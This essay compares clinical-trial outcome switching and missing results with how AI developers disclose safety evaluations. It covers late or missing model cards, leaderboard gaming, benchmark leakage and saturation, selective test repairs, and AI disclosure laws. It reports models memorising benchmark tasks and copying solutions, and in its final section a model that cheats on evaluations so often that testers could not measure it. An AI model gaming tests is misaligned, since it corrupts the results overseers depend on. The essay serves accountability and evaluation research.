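Registration after the fact is common too. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* examined 1,091 trials that finished collecting their main data between 2014 and 2017 at seven universities. Researchers had registered 64% of them in advance. For the other 393, readers can't rule out that the researchers saw some data before listing their outcomes.

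### Switched outcomes

Researchers can register a trial's outcomes clearly and early and still report different ones, which is called *outcome switching*. The COMPare project at Oxford checked for this in every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015, as the papers came out. The team compared each paper with the protocol written before the trial, or with the registry entry if there was no such protocol.

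All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a reporting guideline that allows researchers to change their outcomes after a trial starts if the paper declares and explains the change. Goldacre and colleagues therefore counted declared changes as correct reporting.

They still found undeclared discrepancies in 58 of the 67 trials, and wrote to the journal about each one.

| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes reported correctly | Letters sent | Letters published |
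|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 25% | 2 | 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 82% | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 20 | 16 |
| *NEJM* | 22 | 96% | 20 | 0 |

The *BMJ* figure is based on only four outcomes. Across all the journals, papers correctly reported 76% of primary outcomes and 55% of secondary ones. They also added an average of 5.4 new outcomes each without saying they were new.

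The figure of 58 out of 67 may overstate the problem, since one missing secondary outcome was enough to prompt a letter. In the hepatitis C trial, the researchers had registered the number of patients who stopped treatment because of side effects as a primary outcome, but the paper reported it as a secondary one. Only one patient in 624 had stopped, so the switch did not hide a bad result.

COMPare didn't test whether the changes made treatments look better. Goldacre and colleagues cite a 2015 review of 27 earlier studies, in which the median share of trials with a discrepancy in a primary outcome was 31%. Eight of those studies looked at the effect on statistical significance, and switching favoured significant results in half of the trials.

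The journals' replies are the more worrying part of the project. *NEJM* and *JAMA* rejected every letter, while *The Lancet* published most of them but took an average of 150 days. *NEJM* and *JAMA* both said they lacked the space to report every outcome, although their papers included outcomes that had not been specified in advance. *NEJM* also denied ever having required authors to follow CONSORT.

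CONSORT allows trials to change their outcomes if they declare the changes, because a trial's original plan can turn out to be wrong. Editors at *Annals* made the same point when they wrote that specifying outcomes in advance was "not an altar at which to worship". But the papers declared only about 14% of the new outcomes they added. Goldacre and colleagues declared the two outcomes they added at the end of their own study.

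### Late results and unused fines

*Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) followed 4,209 trials that were due to report results under the 2007 law. Only 41% reported within the one-year deadline, and 64% had reported by the time of the study.

More recent figures are only a little better. In April 2026, the FDA announced that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the law had no results on ClinicalTrials.gov. King & Spalding's *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* notes that the agency didn't disclose which period it had examined, so it isn't clear that this is progress since 2020. In Europe, sponsors post results by the legal deadline for only 48% of trials, according to Pkhakadze's *Key Finding* (2026).

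The FDA has never imposed these penalties on anyone. At \$10,000 a day, a sponsor that is a year late could owe \$3.65 million, and The Good Men Project cites an estimate that the agency could have collected more than \$120 billion. As of April 2026, the FDA had sent 232 Pre-Notices since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021, according to FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*. The first formal notice went to Acceleron Pharma, fourteen years after Congress passed the law. In October 2026, the FDA sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

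The FDA's restraint is partly deliberate. The campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines petitioned the agency to send at least 250 Pre-Notices a year and to fine sponsors that ignored formal notices. Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting* reports that the FDA agreed to make its Pre-Notices public but refused to commit to fines, citing its discretion.

Most sponsors report their results, but explanations differ for why others don't. The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, said in the April announcement that companies "far too often" suppress unfavourable results. Sensible Medicine's *The FDA has an invisible clinical trials problem* argues that most sponsors that fail to report don't know about the duty or don't keep track of it.

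The reason a result is missing affects what readers should infer from it. Suppose half of all trials succeed and 30% of results are missing. If sponsors forget to publish successes and failures equally often, half of the missing results are failures. If they publish 90% of their successes and only 50% of their failures, 30% of results are still missing, but 83% of those are failures.

Most of the evidence suggests that sponsors fail to report results through neglect rather than to hide them. DeVito and colleagues found that companies reported on time more often than universities and other non-commercial sponsors did, although companies have more money at stake. Europe's drug regulator had no legal power to enforce reporting, but it raised reporting rates substantially by sending reminder emails. A sponsor determined to hide a bad result could have ignored them. But the reminders may have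 worked only on sponsors with nothing to hide.

The FDA tried the same approach on 30 March 2026, when it sent messages to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials.

### Readers who don't compare

A public registry reveals a switched outcome only if somebody compares the entry with the paper. *NEJM* told COMPare that any interested reader could do this. The comparison took the COMPare team one to seven hours per trial, and a doctor reading a paper between appointments won't spend that long.

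Readers who check the registry may find results that differ from those in the published paper. In *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications*, Talebi, Redberg and Ross (2020) studied late-stage trials published in high-impact journals and found at least one discrepancy between the registry's results and the paper's in 74% of them.

Editors are much better placed than readers to compare a trial's registration with its published report, since one check would serve everyone, but some left the job to others. *JAMA*, for example, told COMPare that errors in a registration were more a matter for those who ran the registry.

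### What worked

Registration itself became common. None of the early NHLBI trials were registered before publication, but all of the later ones were. Journals had leverage because researchers wanted to publish in them, and an editor can check in a minute whether and when a trial was registered. Checking a paper's outcomes against the registry entry takes hours, and it may mean delaying or rejecting a paper that the journal would like to publish.

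The registry also made it possible to count missing results. Oxford's Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science runs a public tracker that lists overdue trials by sponsor, which it set up because the FDA wasn't publicly tracking compliance. The FDA found the trials for its 2026 mailing by searching the registry for those more than a year past completion with no results. Neither could have done this without a public registry where sponsors had to list their trials before they knew the results.

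Reminders cost almost nothing to send, and they worked in Europe because much of the problem seems to have been inattention. Nicholas DeVito, who helped build the Oxford tracker, worries that the FDA won't repeat its mailing. The FDA has yet to impose a fine, so we don't know whether fines would bring in the results that reminders don't.

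## Are such commitments kept? The record of AI developers

AI developers don't generally register their tests before running them, so nobody can count their missing results the way the Bennett Institute counts overdue clinical trials. Outsiders can check only whether a report appeared, when it appeared, and whether it covers what the company promised.

### What companies promised

In July 2023, seven US companies made eight voluntary commitments at the White House, and more companies joined that September. The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), commits each company to publish a report on every significant new model it releases to the public. The report should include "the safety evaluations conducted", the model's main limitations, its effects on problems such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

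Read literally, "the safety evaluations conducted" means all of them, but the companies named no tests, methods or deadlines, and they could withhold results on dangerous capabilities that they thought it irresponsible to publish. The promise also covers only models more powerful than the company's best existing one. An Associated Press report published by PBS, *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023), noted that the July version did not specify who would hold the companies to account.

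Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They promised to be open about how they assess risks, set thresholds and apply safeguards, and to explain what part governments and other outsiders play, according to the copy in the AGORA policy database (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). A company can withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Each company decides for itself whether these exceptions apply. It can also change its approach if it publishes its reasons.

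The signatories did accept one firm deadline. Each had to publish a safety framework (a policy for managing severe risks) by the next summit, held in France in February 2025. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) counted twelve companies with published frameworks, only ten of which were among the sixteen original signatories. The six signatories without one were IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.

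OpenAI was more specific about tests in May 2025, when it opened its *Safety evaluations hub* (2025). This web page covers tests of whether a model refuses forbidden requests, whether it resists attempts to get round its training, how often it makes factual errors, and whether it follows the right instructions when they conflict. OpenAI also named several of the benchmarks and explained how it scored them. For one benchmark, it reports how safe a model remains against the most effective 10% of attacks on each question, which is a demanding standard.

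However, OpenAI called the hub's contents "a subset" of its safety tests and said it would update the hub "periodically" and replace tests that no longer distinguished between models. None of the four kinds of test measures whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has committed the company since February 2026 to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. In each report, the company explains how its models' capabilities, the threats it worries about and its safeguards fit together, and how much risk remains. This schedule is harder to evade than a promise tied to launches, because the company can't postpone a report by calling a launch a preview. But Anthropic still decides which tests go into each report.

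| | Which tests? | Which method? | By when? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | topics only | not fixed | not fixed |
| Seoul, 2024 | topics only | not fixed | fixed for the safety framework only |
| OpenAI's hub, 2025 | four kinds, which OpenAI can change | partly described | "periodically" |
| Anthropic's Risk Reports, 2026 | topics only | not fixed | every three to six months |

None of these is fully fixed disclosure, which would let a reader tell which result was missing on the day it was due.

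### Gemini 2.5 Pro: a card three weeks late

Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in late March 2025 without a model card. On 2 April, a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). Google published the six-page card on 16 April.

In its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google promised a detailed technical report once per model family, after the 2.5 series became generally available. It also promised separate reports on dangerous capabilities at "regular cadences". The technical report appeared in late June, about three months after the public first got access to Gemini 2.5 Pro.

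Google called any suggestion that it had gone back on its commitments "inaccurate" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). The commitments lend this some support, since neither the White House nor the Seoul text sets a date for a model report. But a safety report is most useful to people deciding whether to use or allow a model, and they had to wait three weeks for this one. Google could hardly argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro was too weak to need a report, since it had advertised the model as beating its rivals by "meaningful margins".

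Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, suggested that the card might be thin because Google had not finished its safety tests, or because it had adopted a policy of withholding results until the full release. This is the ambiguity in Dye's model. Google said it had tested the AI model, which makes the first explanation less likely, although it could have finished only some of the tests.

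In August 2025, 60 UK lawmakers signed an open letter, PauseAI UK's *Dear Sir Demis* (2025), accusing Google DeepMind of failing to honour the Seoul commitments. According to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025), they asked the company to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a set timetable, and to name its outside testers and the dates of their tests. These changes would have determined when Google had to publish each report, but not which tests it had to include.

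Google replied that it was meeting its commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute had tested Gemini 2.5. It hadn't answered when Fortune asked in April whether the institute had tested the model.

Google seems to have been more punctual since then. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page gives the date of each card's latest update. The cards for Gemini 3 Pro (18 November 2025) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (2 September 2026) were last updated on the day each model launched, so both must have been out by launch day. When the update date is later than the launch, outsiders can't tell from the page whether the card was late or was published on time and edited afterwards. For example, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 and last updated its card on 13 October. Outsiders could check such cases if the page also listed the original publication dates.

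### GPT-4.1: no card at all

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and said it would not publish a safety report because the model was "not a frontier model". It pointed out that its reasoning models, such as o3, did better on many benchmarks. Kahn and Nolan note that OpenAI also promoted GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, whose risks it had judged to be below its safety thresholds. Without a report, outsiders couldn't tell whether GPT-4.1 had crossed those thresholds.

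OpenAI has a good defence based on the wording of its promises. The White House commitments cover only models that advance the frontier, and the Seoul commitments cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so OpenAI could withhold the report without breaking either promise.

This exemption is large, because a cheaper model just behind the frontier may have far more users than the best one. It also means readers can infer little from a missing card about how the tests went, and the company itself judges whether the exemption applies.

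OpenAI did publish some results a month later. Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* mentions GPT-4.1 among the models on the company's new hub. But a full system card would normally have covered dangerous capabilities too.

OpenAI and Meta had similar problems that spring. OpenAI published the system card for its research tool, Deep Research, weeks after launching it, and Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as short as Google's.

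### xAI's reports

At the launch of Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, Elon Musk called the model "post-graduate, Ph.D. level in everything". The hour-long demonstration didn't mention the antisemitic posts Grok had produced the day before (Axios, *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"*, 2025). A week later, xAI had still not published a system card. It claimed to have run internal evaluations but gave no details (Nolan, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, 2025).

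xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is marked as updated on 20 August, six weeks after the model's launch. By signing the Seoul commitments, xAI had promised to be open about its risk assessments, but like Google, it had not committed to a date.

*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out that xAI also didn't say whether it had met its 1-in-20 limit on answering restricted queries. Readers knew which result to look for and which outcome the company wanted, so in this case its silence gave them good reason to suspect a bad result.

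In April 2026, xAI published a more conventional safety report, the *Grok 4.20 System Card*, with sections on malicious use, loss of control, cyberattacks, manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For the later Grok 4.5, xAI said the card's primary purpose was instead to detail the model's capabilities "to inform where this model is most useful". Such a card can still contain safety results, but readers have less reason to expect any particular one.

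xAI states in the card for Grok 4.6 that its results come from the version it finally deployed, unless it says otherwise. This assurance keeps readers from mistaking an earlier, safer version's score for that of the version they will use.

Outside graders thought xAI's overall safety record had worsened. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and received a failing grade, as did DeepSeek and Mistral. Anthropic came first overall, and OpenAI led on risk assessment because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with several outside testers. The institute campaigns on AI risk. Its grades also cover much more than publishing results, so they don't measure whether companies kept particular promises.

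### Twenty-seven tries at a leaderboard

A company can keep its promises about safety reports and still be selective about the results that attract the most public attention. The best-known example comes from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where users ask two unnamed models a question and vote for the better answer. The votes determine each model's rating.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few companies could test many private versions of a model on the Arena and withdraw scores they didn't want. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. The paper also estimates that Google received 19.2% of all the Arena's data and OpenAI 20.4%. Combined, 83 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, received 29.7%. In the paper's experiments, training on even a limited amount of extra Arena data improved performance on Arena-style questions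 by up to 112% in relative terms. Some of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

How much a company gains from testing 27 versions depends on why their scores differ. If all 27 are equally good, and luck in the voting follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best score will be about 20 points too high on average. New votes after release would remove this advantage. If voters really do prefer some versions, the advantage will last, though it may reflect how well a version pleases voters more than its general ability.

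LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed the paper's facts and methods. It said that every developer was welcome to submit more models, and that one company's choice to run more tests wasn't unfair to another. It also argued that publishing scores for unreleased models made no sense because the public couldn't check them.

That last argument doesn't apply to the *number* of private versions, which LMArena could publish without any scores. Leaderboard readers needed this number to discount Meta's best result properly but didn't have it.

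The version of Llama 4 that Meta released to the public also differed from the one that ranked second on the Arena. The ranked version was adapted for conversation, and Meta had labelled it experimental in its announcement. When LMArena added the released version, it ranked 32nd. LMArena said that Meta's interpretation of Arena policy wasn't what it expected from developers, and it tightened the policy.

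### What the safety frameworks commit companies to

Stelling and colleagues, working at the non-profit SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. A company that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could promise much more by adopting each other's existing practices.

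On publishing and sharing test results, Anthropic scored 77%, OpenAI and Microsoft 64%, and Google DeepMind 43%. Google DeepMind said it would aim to tell governments about some dangerous results but didn't commit to sharing results with the public. OpenAI's promise applied to "major deployments", so the company could still release another model like GPT-4.1 without a safety report.

Most companies also left the timing of tests open, and seven of the twelve scored 10% or less on this point. Anthropic got full marks for stating how often it would test, measured by both time and added computing power. Naver promised to test every three months or whenever performance increased sixfold.

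All twelve developers scored zero on promising not to interfere with outsiders' findings. At the time, no framework guaranteed that an outside tester could publish an unwelcome report. Some developers have since offered embedded evaluators more access and independence.

These scores measure only what companies wrote. A company might ignore a detailed framework or publish everything under a vague one. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Their more serious criticism is that companies use phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" for important decisions. With such wording, an outsider often can't tell whether a company has kept its promise.

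### Where law replaces promise

The European Union's AI Act requires the developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them and to assess and reduce serious risks. Developers can show compliance by signing a code of practice. Signatories give the EU's AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model, but need to publish only summaries, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

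California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law therefore sets a date for publication, which the White House and Seoul promises did not. Developers can redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow.

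The law doesn't name any tests, so a company that ran fifty can still decide which ones count as part of its risk assessment. It does prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which might cover an extreme case of selective reporting.

A company can also be fined for breaking its own framework, up to \$1 million per violation. Stelling and colleagues say it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. A framework is hard to enforce when the company can reasonably claim to have meant something else. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law with GPT-5.3-Codex, a model OpenAI treated as high-risk for cyberattacks. It argued that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself at that level of risk. OpenAI replied that its wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied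 only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's law and sets fines of up to \$1 million for a first violation and \$3 million for later ones.

For a company with \$20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum European fine would be \$600 million, while an American fine of \$1 million would be less than half an hour's revenue. The American fines probably deter such a company less than the publicity and legal trouble that come with them. The record of clinical trials suggests that the size of a fine matters little if regulators never impose it.

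Illinois has chosen audits, while the other laws rely mainly on companies to describe their own conduct. An auditor could find tests that were omitted from a published summary, but only with access to the company's test records.

OpenAI now separates what the law requires from what it does voluntarily. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers specific legal obligations, including model reporting, while its older Preparedness Framework also covers practices that go "beyond current legal requirements". This makes it easier to see which promises a regulator might enforce, but it may also make the voluntary ones easier to drop.

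### Government tests with secret results

A government can test models itself, so the developer doesn't choose the tests. But the government may not tell the public what it finds.

In May 2026, President Trump scrapped an order on the day he was due to sign it, according to CIO Dive. The order would have set up voluntary government reviews of AI models before release. In August, Axios reported that the White House would not release its updated framework for voluntary testing. An opinion article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complains that the public won't learn which companies the framework covers, what the criteria are, who the government's "trusted partners" are, or how the models performed. It argues that such a scheme is worse than none, because people will suspect favouritism whether the government approves a model or objects to it.

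"Worse than none" is probably too strong. Officials who see a bad result can press the company to fix the problem even if the public never hears about it, and companies can't easily prepare for secret questions. The article itself accepts that some details should stay classified.

The tests give observers outside government almost no evidence, though. If the government never blocks a release, the public learns nothing about a model's results from its release. If it sometimes does, the public can infer that a released model's results weren't bad enough to block it, but not how bad they would have to be. The government could, without revealing any test questions, publish its criteria and a list of the models it has tested, so that observers would at least know which results exist.

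### Who can rewrite the promise

Most of these promises come from companies that can change them. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it assesses before release. Kahn and Nolan report that it also said it would consider releasing a model with a "critical risk" if a competitor had already released a similar one. Some experts praised OpenAI for being open about the changes, and others were alarmed by them.

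Anthropic's February 2026 policy, which introduced the Risk Reports, also dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. xAI (2025) wrote at the end of that year that it planned to "continuously review and adjust" its framework.

A company may revise its policy for reasons other than evasion, such as the need to replace tests that no longer work. If it changes its list of tests before running them, it is still bound to publish the results, but if it changes the list afterwards, it has returned to discretionary disclosure.

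Suppose one system in three is good and companies use a perfect test, but three in ten companies with a bad system rewrite their policy after seeing the result so that they can report a pass. Readers who can't see the rewriting should be only 62.5% confident that a system with a reported pass is good.

Now suppose there is a public, dated log of changes, and companies with good systems also revise late three times in ten, for innocent reasons. A pass without a late revision then makes readers certain that the system is good. A pass after a late revision leaves their confidence at 33%, where it started. The log stops late revisions from damaging the credibility of companies that don't make them, although it doesn't prevent the revisions themselves. It also gives a company with a good system a reason to make its changes before testing.

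Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification, and they similarly argue for change logs. California's law now requires something close to a change log, since a company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

A sender bound by others can't change its promise without their agreement. A scientist with a registered report has to ask the journal's editor, and a developer that has handed publication to an outside evaluator has to ask the evaluator. Outsiders can give way too, as the abandoned White House order shows, but unlike the developer, they don't usually stand to gain from a particular test result.

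California's law falls between these two cases. The state enforces the framework, but the company writes it, so a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less. A breach of a 1 in 20 limit is much easier to see than a breach of a promise to use good judgement. The law may have had nothing to do with xAI's move from figures to vaguer wording, but it gives every company's lawyers a reason to recommend the same change. A legal requirement to publish named results would remove the option of promising less.

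## Does a fixed set of tests stay informative as AI systems change?

A law or promise that names particular tests must do so before the developer has built the models it covers. AI tests become outdated quickly, so a list that was demanding when a company agreed to it may give readers very little information two models later. Developers therefore have a reasonable argument for choosing tests separately for each release.

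### How tests wear out

A test is *saturated* when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems run by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the set has 43 problems, two of them public. OpenAI reported 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra, which matches 40 of the 41 private problems, so the next model can beat Astra by one problem at most. A company that had promised to publish its Tier 4 score for years could easily keep that promise, but readers would learn almost nothing from the new scores.

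Saturation works a little differently in tests of dangerous abilities, where a low score is reassuring. Once models reach the top score, the test still shows that the ability exists, but not how much further the next model goes. On ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks, Astra scored 100% and the older GPT-5.6 Sol 78.5%. On a version that OpenAI built from vulnerabilities of the previous three months, Astra scored 39% and Sol 5.5%. The newer version separates the two models far better, but the drop in scores doesn't measure how much they had memorised, because the newer problems may be harder.

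Tests also *leak* when their questions or answers end up in the text that models train on. In SWE-bench Verified, models have to fix 500 real problems in open-source software. OpenAI created the test in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company used GPT-5 to question models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the tasks. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only its ID. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One needed a parameter that the task description didn't mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it knew about the parameter from the software's later history.

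The tasks were almost impossible because the tests were faulty. Engineers checked 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model didn't reliably solve in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in at least 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks (16% of the whole set). Many of the tests rejected correct solutions, for example because they required a function name that the task never mentioned. If all 82 tasks are impossible without inside knowledge, a model without it can score at most about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so a gain of a few more points would have been better evidence of leakage than of skill.

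As a replacement, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, which Scale AI had introduced the previous September as "contamination-resistant" in *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025). Within eight months, the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. In July 2026, OpenAI estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

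| Test | Review published | Tasks with errors | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | February 2026 | at least 82 of 500 (16%) | OpenAI stopped reporting it |
| FrontierMath, all tiers | June 2026 | 147 of 350 (42%) | Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12 |
| SWE-bench Pro | July 2026 | 200 to 249 of 731 (27% to 34%) | OpenAI withdrew its recommendation |

(The percentages aren't directly comparable, since the first review looked only at tasks that models often failed.)

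Keeping a test secret protects it from leaks but makes its faults harder to find. Anyone could inspect the public SWE-bench tasks, but outsiders couldn't check most FrontierMath problems. ISED suggests publishing part of a test and holding back the rest as a control. If a model does much better on the public part, it was probably trained on those questions. ISED thinks evaluators would have to hold back a large share of the questions, because developers can use the published ones to generate similar training material.

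Flawed tests don't strictly require giving developers discretion over what they publish. A developer bound to publish its SWE-bench Pro score could add a warning that 30% of the tasks are broken, though some readers will see the score and miss the warning.

### Training for the test

Models can pick up test questions by accident, but a developer that knows which scores it must publish also has a reason to practise for them. Suppose readers care about a model's average score on fifty safety tests, all of which start at 50, and the developer has promised to publish five of them. A month of general safety work raises all fifty scores by 1 point. A month of practice on the five named tests raises those by 3 points and leaves the other forty-five where they were. After ten months:

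| | Five published tests | Average of all fifty |
|---|---|---|
| General safety work | 60 | 60 |
| Practice on the named tests | 80 | 53 |

A developer looks better if it practises on the tests. Readers who realise this can treat a score of 80 as a 53, but the model is still less safe than it would have been without the practice.

If a developer knows the test questions in advance, it can practise on them, which makes the results less informative whether or not it has committed to publishing them. Letting the developer choose what to publish doesn't solve this, because it can practise on five tests of its own choosing and then publish those results.

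The developer could instead promise to publish its results on five tests that an outsider picks at random from the fifty after training ends. A month of general work then raises the expected published score by 1 point, while a month of practice on any five tests raises it by only 0.3 (5 × 3 / 50). General work becomes the better strategy, and the developer still can't drop a bad result. This works only if the pool is too broad to practise on all of it.

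There is fairly good evidence that exposure to a test raises scores. OpenAI found that models which had seen SWE-bench problems in training were more likely to solve them, and extra Chatbot Arena data improved performance on Arena-style questions in the experiments described earlier. It is unknown how often developers deliberately seek such exposure. Epoch AI discloses that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. This gave OpenAI an opportunity to train on those problems that its rivals lacked, though it doesn't show that OpenAI did so.

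### Justified changes and convenient ones

In July 2026, OpenAI investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's poor results on ARC-AGI-3's puzzle games. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages when the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI argued that these settings match how people use its products, which is a good reason to prefer them.

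A developer that looks for faults in its tests only when scores are low can end up overstating its results, even if every repair is justified. Suppose it runs ten tests on a model whose true score on each is 60. Faults lower two of the results to 50 and raise two others to 70, so the average is correct. If the developer investigates only the low results, it corrects those two to 60 and reports an average of 62, which is two points too high.

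OpenAI's review of SWE-bench Verified had a similar limitation. It checked tasks that a model often failed, which uncovers tests that reject good answers but mostly misses tests that accept bad ones. The later review of SWE-bench Pro looked for both. For 9.4% of that benchmark's tasks, the issue human reviewers chose most often was tests that let incomplete fixes pass. OpenAI used each review to abandon a benchmark, not to raise its own score, so I don't see much self-interest in the first review's limitation.

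Deciding which tasks are broken also takes judgement. OpenAI counted 200 broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro using an automated review, and 249 using human reviewers. Suppose a developer removes 200 tasks, and its model passes 400 of the remaining 531, or 75%. If the developer finds grounds for removing 49 more tasks that the model failed, the score rises to 83%.

Developers often change the set-up even when the test stays the same. By May 2026, Anthropic had changed how it ran SWE-bench Verified in most releases since Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It tested that model on 489 of the 500 tasks and gave it a planning tool. For Claude 4, it used all 500 tasks, removed the tool and turned reasoning off. For Claude Opus 4.6, it turned reasoning on and averaged 25 runs, and for Opus 4.7 it averaged 5 runs. Starting with o3-mini, OpenAI used 477 tasks. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* uses 484, the number it could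 validate on its own systems.

Averaging more runs makes a score steadier, but changes to the tools, the reasoning or the tasks can still shift it. If a model solves 80% of 477 tasks, its score on the full set of 500 could be anywhere from 76% to 81%, depending on the 23 omitted tasks. These changes may have mundane causes, such as runs that fail in the week before a launch. Readers usually can't judge the changes. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of reported results lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce them.

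Some scores change after publication. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the Astra launch post and found that five metrics had changed within hours. Astra's hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and later back to 4.2%. The FrontierMath Tier 4 score of a rival, Claude Fable 5.1, went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83% (36, 32 and 34 of 41 problems). Sol's score on the fresh version of ExploitBench doubled to 11.5%, and OpenAI then said it might reverse the change because customers couldn't buy the reasoning level behind the higher figure.

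Some of the edits favoured Anthropic, and OpenAI said it was correcting the numbers to give its best estimate of the performance available to users. The post also stated its rule for selecting scores, "the maximum at any effort". That rule still left room for interpretation, as the 11.5% shows, and it also favours lucky results. A draft sent to journalists gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, which matches ARC Prize's result at maximum reasoning effort with the more generous harness. The published post used the 99.9% from a lower effort setting. More reasoning should help if it has any effect, so the extra 1.3 points may well be noise.

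### Reading one figure or all of them

Readers can reach very different conclusions from accurate figures for the same model:

| Figure | What a reader might conclude from it alone |
|---|---|
| Astra scores 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 | It is far ahead of earlier models but hasn't mastered the games. |
| Astra scores 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 | It has mastered the games. |
| Sol's time horizon is 11.3 hours | It is about level with Claude Opus 4.6. |
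| Sol's time horizon is 71 hours | It can often do nearly two weeks of human work. |
| Sol's time horizon is over 270 hours | It can often do nearly seven weeks of human work. |

(The comparisons for 11.3 and 270 hours come from Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.)

Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores show that its performance depends heavily on what the software lets it remember. The 62.7% is the one to compare with other models, and the 99.9% is a better guide for customers who will use OpenAI's memory features. OpenAI's launch table compared the 99.9% with 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 and mentioned Astra's different harness only in a footnote. TNW reports that Opus 5 cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia, so most of that 70-point gap may have little to do with the models.

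A reader who sees all three time horizons learns mainly that the measurement has broken down, since the highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. METR gives a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours for the 11.3-hour estimate and 13 to 11,400 hours for the 71-hour one. The second interval is so wide because leaving out the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR instead used other benchmarks and the long-term trend to judge that Sol wasn't far beyond the best existing models. Readers also learn that Sol cheats a great deal, which could matter more to them than its time horizon.

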